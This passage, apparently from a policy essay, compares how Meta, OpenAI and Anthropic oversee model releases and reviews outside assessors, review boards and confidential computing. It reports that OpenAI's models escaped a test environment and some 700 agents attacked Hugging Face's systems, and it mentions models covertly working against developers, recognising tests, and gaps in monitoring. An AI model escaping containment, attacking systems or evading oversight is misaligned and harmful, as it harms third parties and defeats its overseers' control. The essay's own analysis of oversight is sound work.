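If Meta's directors refused to release a model, Zuckerberg, as majority holder, could ordinarily remove them by written consent. Federal rules would require Meta to notify the other shareholders at least 20 days before the removal took effect. If the board's power over releases came from a resolution, the new directors could revoke it at their first meeting. If the power were in the certificate of incorporation, they would have to propose an amendment and wait out a second notice period, for a total of at least 40 days. Either route could be quicker than waiting out a two-month delay. Zuckerberg would probably never need to do this, because directors who know he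 can replace them have a reason to give way earlier.

Meta's directors have some influence over Zuckerberg. A special committee of independent directors reviewed the new share structure before the board adopted it, and Zuckerberg signed a contract restricting when he can sell his new shares. Courts look closely at deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, which gives a committee leverage in negotiating them. But a committee would not have that leverage over a model release, because a release is not a deal of that kind.

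The directors also owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) describe the purpose of sound decision-making as "enhancing long-term value for Meta shareholders". Directors could justify refusing a dangerous release by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company, but it would be harder to justify refusing a profitable one whose harms would fall on strangers and be difficult to trace.

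Zuckerberg concedes that Meta is "a founder-controlled company" but says the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases. He encourages the other labs to adopt similar structures. He is largely right about the chief executives, but OpenAI already has a committee with a more explicit power than the one he describes.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's commercial company through special shares that let it appoint every director. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model. But the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.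 The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written confirmation of this power before they let the restructuring go ahead.

The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so investors cannot vote them out. Investors have some power over the commercial board, where a two-thirds vote can remove a director, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded in November 2025. The committee's four members at that time were Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

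OpenAI's directors have a legal duty better suited to overseeing releases than Meta's directors have. The nonprofit's directors serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Even the commercial company's directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions under the company's certificate of incorporation.

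Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, reports that the committee has a contractual right to approve company actions relating to safety and security, but that OpenAI has not published the wording. OpenAI also has not released the nonprofit board's written decision setting out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions count as safety and security matters. Depending on the definition, the committee's right could cover almost any release, or it might leave out the decision to keep training a model that has misbehaved.

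The committee has used its power, however. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice. Many other times, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. These requests may be more useful than formal ones, since a director can delay a launch by asking for data without accusing anyone of recklessness. Kolter's testimony also indicates that the committee looks at models before release. No comparable account exists for Meta's board or Anthropic's trust.

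Kolter said the company had not pushed back. That could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has so far asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. The campaigners note that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. Two uncontested delays are good evidence that the committee can delay releases, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it held back OpenAI's most important model for two months while a rival was launching.

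Critics doubt that it would. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that members might need "a lot of intestinal fortitude" to block a release under commercial pressure. His guest Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, who had campaigned against the restructuring, thought that whether they did so would depend on who they were. He thought the team was quite good, but warned that leaving the work to four volunteer directors without staff would be a big mistake. Nearly a year later, the campaigners could find no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help with oversight, although it had hired several people for grant-making. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

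The two boards also have almost the same members, so most of the nonprofit's directors are supervising themselves when they supervise the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the problem slightly. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, and in September 2026 the nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

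The information that reaches the committee may matter more than its members' courage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the chronology in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July agents (copies of the models working on their own) crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

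These were all decisions about testing, and staff made them before there was any release to halt. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could in principle have intervened, but only if someone had thought the warnings worth reporting. OpenAI has since announced that the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee would probably gain more influence from a right to receive incident reports within days than from another power to block launches.

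### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI once had a board with more formal power than the committee has now. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the business, and no investor could vote them out. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors pressed for his return. Four days after his dismissal, the company agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

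This did not require anyone to break a rule or amend a document. The directors could legally have kept to their decision, but the company they controlled would have lost most of its employees. Under the rule for when a promise binds, this was a revision, because the board reversed its own decision under pressure. Writing a power into a certificate of incorporation does not prevent such a reversal.

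An independent review, however, found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode did not test safety oversight. Delaying one model by a month would not threaten everybody's job at once, as removing a popular chief executive does. The directors also gave the public very little explanation. A board that could point to a failed test might keep the support of some staff, particularly those who had joined because of the company's safety promises.

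But employees who own shares have much the same interest in a valuable launch as investors do, and the more a delay costs, the more of them will object to it. Later directors also know that most of the 2023 board had to leave soon after dismissing Altman, even though the board had full power over the company. D'Angelo, who presumably remembers this, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman, but he kept his seat and was on the Safety and Security Committee two years later.

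### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public in November. The trust controls four of the seven seats. It has places for five trustees, and its rules are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic has announced that they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

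The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

The founders control the other three seats. The company has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A company whose members are the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and selling more shares to the public does not reduce that percentage. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree how to vote, the special share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary voting shares (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's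 IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The founders' majority gives them less power than Zuckerberg's gives him, because his votes can elect Meta's whole board, while theirs elect fewer than half of Anthropic's directors. They ordinarily cannot vote out directors whom the trust has chosen. If those directors refused to release a model, the founders would have to persuade them, persuade the trustees to replace them, or change the trust.

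But those directors may never get a vote on a release, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions under its safety policy. Frazier said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for those officers to defer to the board on a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Outsiders can't tell from the committee's existence whether it can stop a launch.

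The trustees are further removed from release decisions than the directors. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can probably do this only through the directors it appoints. The trust gets advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis by the pseudonymous loops, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. The trustees could use that notice to brief their directors or replace them, but an ordinary product launch may not trigger it.

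The trust has a board majority only if the trustees fill all four of its seats. As loops noted in early October, one of the four had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left the trust's appointees as three of six directors, and the certificate of incorporation allowed the chief executive to break a tie. The trust therefore lacked a majority for about five months, though the trustees could have restored it at any time by appointing a director.

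Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore turn down a profitable release for the public's sake more easily than Meta's directors could, but they aren't required to put safety first.

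Most criticism of the trust has concerned the rules for changing it. Before the flotation, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an early account of the design, describes a way for a large enough majority of stockholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own agreement as well as large majorities of several other classes. Any means of abolishing the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic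 had not published at the time.

Stokel-Walker, writing as the shares began trading, describes the structure as very hard to change without agreement from several parties. How hard it would be for the founders to change it depends on whether their 50.1 per cent counts towards any override. If it does, they would need only a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about 70 per cent of them to reach an 85 per cent threshold. Nobody else could reach either threshold without the founders. The arrangement would then protect the trust well against outside investors, but less well against the founders, whose models it is supposed to help oversee.

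Once Anthropic's founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL. A hostile shareholder would then normally have to win two annual elections to replace most of the directors, whereas Meta's majority holder could do it in weeks. The prospectus also includes plans for the trust's share disappearing, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The board would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but no independent body would choose most of its directors.

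| | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Board of directors | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Trust, acting through the directors it elects |
| Who appoints and removes them | Shareholders; companies tied to Zuckerberg have about 56.1% of votes | The nonprofit's board, which has no shareholders | Trustees choose their successors, and elect and remove four of seven directors |
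| What they see, and when | Not specified | Data before a final review; duty to report incidents unclear | Trust gets advance notice of some major actions |
| Power over a release | Approves criteria; effect of its "reviewing" unclear | Can require safeguards or halt the release | None stated explicitly |
| Duty | To the company and its shareholders | To the mission alone on safety and security | Directors balance profit, people affected and public benefit |
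| Document | None named in the essay | Certificate for the duty; unpublished contract for the approval right | Certificate and trust agreement |

### What a board adds even if someone can overrule it

Directors can discourage a bad release even if they cannot block it. An executive who must bring a model to the board has to justify its release in writing, and more people then know the test results. Meta's two committees already have full access to the company's records, facilities and staff, can hire their own experts at its expense, and must keep written minutes. If Meta gave the same rights to whichever directors review its models, executives would find it much harder to hide a poor result, which would raise d in the earlier inequality.

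Board minutes are a lasting record, so if a model later causes a disaster, a court or an investigator may be able to use them to establish who received a warning and what they did about it. Delaware's courts have allowed shareholders to sue directors for having no system to monitor a danger central to the business, as they did in 2019 over a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Releasing an unsafe model could well be such a danger for a frontier AI developer.

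Overruling a board also attracts attention. When a director of a listed American company leaves, the company has to announce it within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must also describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. These rules apply to Meta and now to Anthropic, but not yet to OpenAI, which is still private. Zuckerberg could replace directors who had rejected a model, but investors, regulators and his own staff would see him do it after he had written that he should not be the sole decision-maker. An open breach would do considerable damage even if the directors lost.

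This argument is persuasive as long as the directors examine the evidence closely and are willing to object. Under both Meta charters, members may rely on what management tells them unless they actually know it is wrong. Courts also rarely punish directors for a decision that turns out badly if they informed themselves and acted in good faith. A board that approves a release after reading a reassuring summary therefore does little to protect the public. The review does protect the directors and the executives, who can later point to the board's approval, so it may even make a bad release less risky for them.

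A few changes would make that outcome less likely. Meta could forbid any release without a recorded vote, so that silence or an unfinished review counts as a refusal. It could give the directors technical staff who report only to them. It could also put the board's power in its certificate of incorporation, with a clause requiring the approval of most of the shares outside Zuckerberg's control to weaken it. He could still replace the directors, but he could no longer use his own votes to take the power away from their successors. Meta's lawyers could easily draft such a clause, and Zuckerberg has the votes to adopt it.

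## Outside auditors, embedded assessors and standalone review boards

Directors depend heavily on what staff tell them, so developers have begun to bring in three kinds of outsiders. An *auditor* checks whether the company followed its published procedures. An *assessor* tests the models and safeguards. A *standalone review board* judges particular decisions.

Auditors, assessors and review boards address different problems, though people often call all of their work "auditing". An auditor checking Anthropic's compliance with its first safety policy could have found that the company finished a round of tests three days late. An assessor could have run harder tests to find out whether the original ones were hard enough, but might not have noticed the missed date. A review board could have ruled that Anthropic should wait for better tests, but only if someone had first told it what was wrong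 with the existing ones.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google proposes annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its stated process. That suits these firms' skills, but under most safety frameworks the decisive step is an executive's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the audit would mainly confirm that the executive had formed this opinion and signed the form. OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits. Zuckerberg's essay does not mention external audits, even though Meta already has an outside assessor for privacy.

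### Why assessors moved inside

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a 2025 account of this testing, OpenAI describes the independent part as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to make a claim about a particular ability. For GPT-5, the topics included deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can learn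 about those by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's internal testing and could not have been caught by any check of a finished model.

An embedded assessor works inside the company and uses some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer first state its safety claims and that the assessor then try to verify or refute them in public. This would give outsiders a baseline that vague release criteria do not provide. For example, a company that had claimed its models never tried to evade oversight during internal use could not easily say later that it had meant something else. Apollo also warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

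### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. METR's task concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

| Assessor | Main question | Access |
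|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
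| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests work? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the terms of a pilot whose scope OpenAI largely controls. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR has more freedom because it sets its own priorities, but its work is narrower, covering only one training run. METR had previously stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found gaps, and the two organizations have provisionally agreed on another such exercise.

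The assessors work on site. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also means the staff should probably assume OpenAI can see what they look at.

The assessors have much more restricted contact with employees than a colleague would. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied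 that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an *attestation*) or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team skipped a test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no document records it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company withhold facts that only its staff know. Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. Drawing on his work with AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) argued in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings exposed the risks of self-policing.

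If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company, and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release but until now has had to rely on management for information.

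The public will see less, because although Transluce has editorial control of its report, OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limitation because OpenAI describes this first phase as focusing on models during training and internal use. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies commonly ask for this so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. But a report published after the launch comes too late to affect the release decision and can only embarrass the company.

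Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was apparently walking back Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge. It presented the pilots as meeting a promise that it and five other companies had made at the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators. In the terms used earlier, this looks like a revision, because OpenAI admitted assessors but wrote detailed terms that were narrower than the pledge.

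Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing those terms. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had expected a team of six to spend four months examining training, testing and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

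Both sides could be reading the published description correctly, because OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints and can choose which ones. But the public learned of the disagreement while the pilot was still under way. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights. Without it, Apollo might have had to choose between leaving quietly and publishing a thin report that OpenAI could cite as evidence that Apollo had found no problems.

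### METR's work at Anthropic

METR had wider access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

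In October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement, in which METR would also publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

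To estimate the acceleration, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

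AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The uncertainty in that result matters more for Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's interval includes rates above and below the threshold, so even eleven weeks of unusually good access did not show whether the company had crossed it.

Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports the conclusions. Having to trust METR instead of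 Anthropic is an improvement as long as METR is independent.

Later reports may disclose more non-public information. For the November study, Anthropic could redact any such information, but the October arrangement allows redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

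METR's access was most valuable when it let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The public version, released in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic said there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, but agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low.

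Anthropic's public statement was literally true if the figure was 1.97, and an auditor might well have passed it. METR could see that Anthropic had left out its own doubts. Otherwise, a near-breach of this kind would almost certainly stay hidden. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The timing may not be a coincidence, although the company said its reason was its expectations about future models.

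An assessor can also accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not adequately show this. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

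### Boards that judge decisions

Assessors report what they find, but none of those at OpenAI or Anthropic can stop a release. The best-known attempt to let outsiders make binding decisions is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board, and it added $150 million in 2022. The trustees manage the money and formally appoint and remove the Board's members, though Meta helped choose the first members.

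Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations on wider policy but need not follow them. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

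Meta can tolerate the Oversight Board's binding power partly because it makes millions of decisions about content, and being overruled on one hardly affects its business. A frontier developer releases a few important models a year, and a ruling against one could lose the company a lead worth billions. The Board also usually rules after a post has appeared, when Meta can still remove or restore it, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. A release board would therefore have to rule before launch, on a decision with a far larger G than any the Oversight Board has handled.

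On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board published an open letter to the people building AI, titled *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. The Board has an interest in the answer because it could be a candidate to provide that oversight, but it also knows better than most how a company's design choices limit a board.

Earlier AI panels had less protection. In March 2019 Google announced an advisory ethics council of eight outsiders. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. Google alone had chosen the members, and no rule protected them from dismissal.

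In 2019 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 most of the board's members opposed even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Resigning put more pressure on Axon than their advice had, but they could not use that pressure again.

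DeepMind Health, a British unit that handled hospital patients' data, set up a panel of independent reviewers in 2016. The panel was free to publish, issued annual reports, and used its budget from DeepMind to commission a security audit. It closed when Google absorbed the unit two years later. The panel depended on a corporate structure that the parent company could reorganise, so the company could end the panel without breaking a promise to the reviewers or disputing their findings.

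### What keeps a reviewer independent

A reviewer needs money that the company it reviews cannot withdraw. Meta cannot reclaim what it has paid into the Oversight Board's trust, but the Board still depends on Meta to pay in more when the money runs low. Transluce and METR avoid part of the problem by refusing payment, but they depend on donors instead. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the donors may own stakes in AI companies. He found that AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that Transluce will use to document its working conditions, does not require donors to disclose such stakes.

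The prospect of a future job can compromise an assessor as much as current payments can. Bak-Coleman finds that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and he imagines a company offering an assessor four times his salary mid-assessment. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which someone may not move between a company and its assessor. A cooling-off period helps only if it lasts long enough to make the job less attractive, and it doesn't prevent a company from buying the assessor outright. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but he thinks its pilot resembles contract work, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

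Someone other than the company also has to appoint and remove the reviewer. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, which is reasonable for security checks but could let OpenAI keep out a difficult critic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an embedded assessor inevitably depends on the company operationally, since it works on the company's premises and uses its laptops.

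Even a well-funded board needs a right to information. When the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven of them entirely. The Board published this fact but could not compel an answer. Embedded assessors cannot compel answers either, and one that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. As Bak-Coleman argues, a standard for current assessments cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage.

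### Who should choose and pay

Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random. They found that the company gave more detail on how to keep assessors independent than any of the other four they studied. If, for example, one of five qualified assessors were lenient, a developer that chose its own assessor could hire that one every year. With a random draw, the developer would get the lenient assessor one year in five on average, and the chance of getting it three years in a row would be 1 in 125. Random assignment would also prevent assessors from winning more work by pleasing the developer.

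There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment does not show what random assignment would achieve alone.

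AI developers would find it harder to copy the design. Measuring pollution is a standard task that many firms can perform, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they need weeks to learn a company's systems. Randomly assigning a new assessor every year would waste much of that knowledge. Longer terms would preserve it, provided the developer could not end them early. A levy on all frontier developers could pay the assessors without letting any one developer control the budget. Random assignment also helps only if the assessor has adequate access. A strict assessor restricted to one part of one model's training might find no more than a lenient one.

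Someone would have to run the fund and decide who qualifies, and if developers controlled that body, the conflict of interest would return. A single company could start smaller by letting an outside institution draw its next assessor from a published list. Anthropic could do this without a law, but it and OpenAI currently select their own assessors.

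## Private modes: how an operator can make itself unable to read conversations

In a *private mode*, the operator is technically unable to read the user's content. This should require less trust than an outside audit or assessment, because the user's own phone checks the servers before sending them anything. Auditors and assessors see only what a developer lets them see, and everyone else has to trust their findings.

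### Promises not to look

Most privacy settings in AI services depend on the company's conduct. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats in ChatGPT, which disappear from the user's ordinary history and open only with a four-digit PIN or the phone's own unlocking method. This is useful on a shared computer, but according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026), the lock does not encrypt chats against OpenAI, change how long the company stores them or affect whether it may train on them. Users could easily assume otherwise, since anyone who resets a forgotten PIN loses the locked chats and OpenAI's support team cannot recover them.

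OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not keep prompts or answers after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

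A customer cannot check whether a provider is keeping a promise of zero retention. In an ordinary data centre, the provider's machines hold the text in readable form while the model processes it, and the customer could not detect a copy made at that moment. The customer would probably learn of a breach only if an employee or an auditor reported it. OpenAI is developing an option to store content under encryption keys that only the customer controls, but this would protect the stored copy, not the text a model is processing.

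*Confidential computing* is meant to close that gap. The processor sets aside part of its memory and encrypts it with keys that never leave the chip, so that neither the administrators nor the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can read it. Apple, Google and Meta all run AI services of this kind, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The same isolation can help protect a developer's model weights from theft, which gives the developer its own reason to pay for it.

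### One prompt, from phone to server and back

Meta has described its Private Processing system in enough detail to trace a single prompt through it, mainly in the white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). Meta built the system for tasks such as summarising unread messages. It announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for temporary conversations with its AI, on 13 May 2026 (PPC Land, *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, 2026). In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that "no one — not even Meta" can read these conversations.

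When a user asks Incognito Chat whether a debt collector can take their car, WhatsApp first hides who is asking. It obtains an anonymous credential, a token proving that the request comes from a genuine user without showing which one. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by Fastly, a separate company, which removes the phone's internet address. Fastly can see where the request came from but can't read it. Meta can open the outer layer of encryption at its gateway, but it doesn't know who sent the request, so it can't steer a chosen person to a compromised machine. In some features, later messages go directly to the selected machine and may show Meta the user's address. The protection then depends on choosing machines at random from a large enough pool.

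The phone next requests proof of what software the machine is running, a step called *remote attestation*. When the machine started, its AMD processor calculated a fingerprint, or *hash*, of the basic software. This short string would change if anyone altered a single character of the code. Each layer of software then checked the fingerprint of the next before loading it.

The phone sends a random number that it will use only once. The isolated machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one private, and requests a report from the processor's security unit. The report links the software's fingerprints, the public key and the random number. The processor signs it with a key derived from a secret fused into that chip and from the versions of its firmware (the chip's built-in software), so a chip with outdated firmware cannot produce the signature of an up-to-date one.

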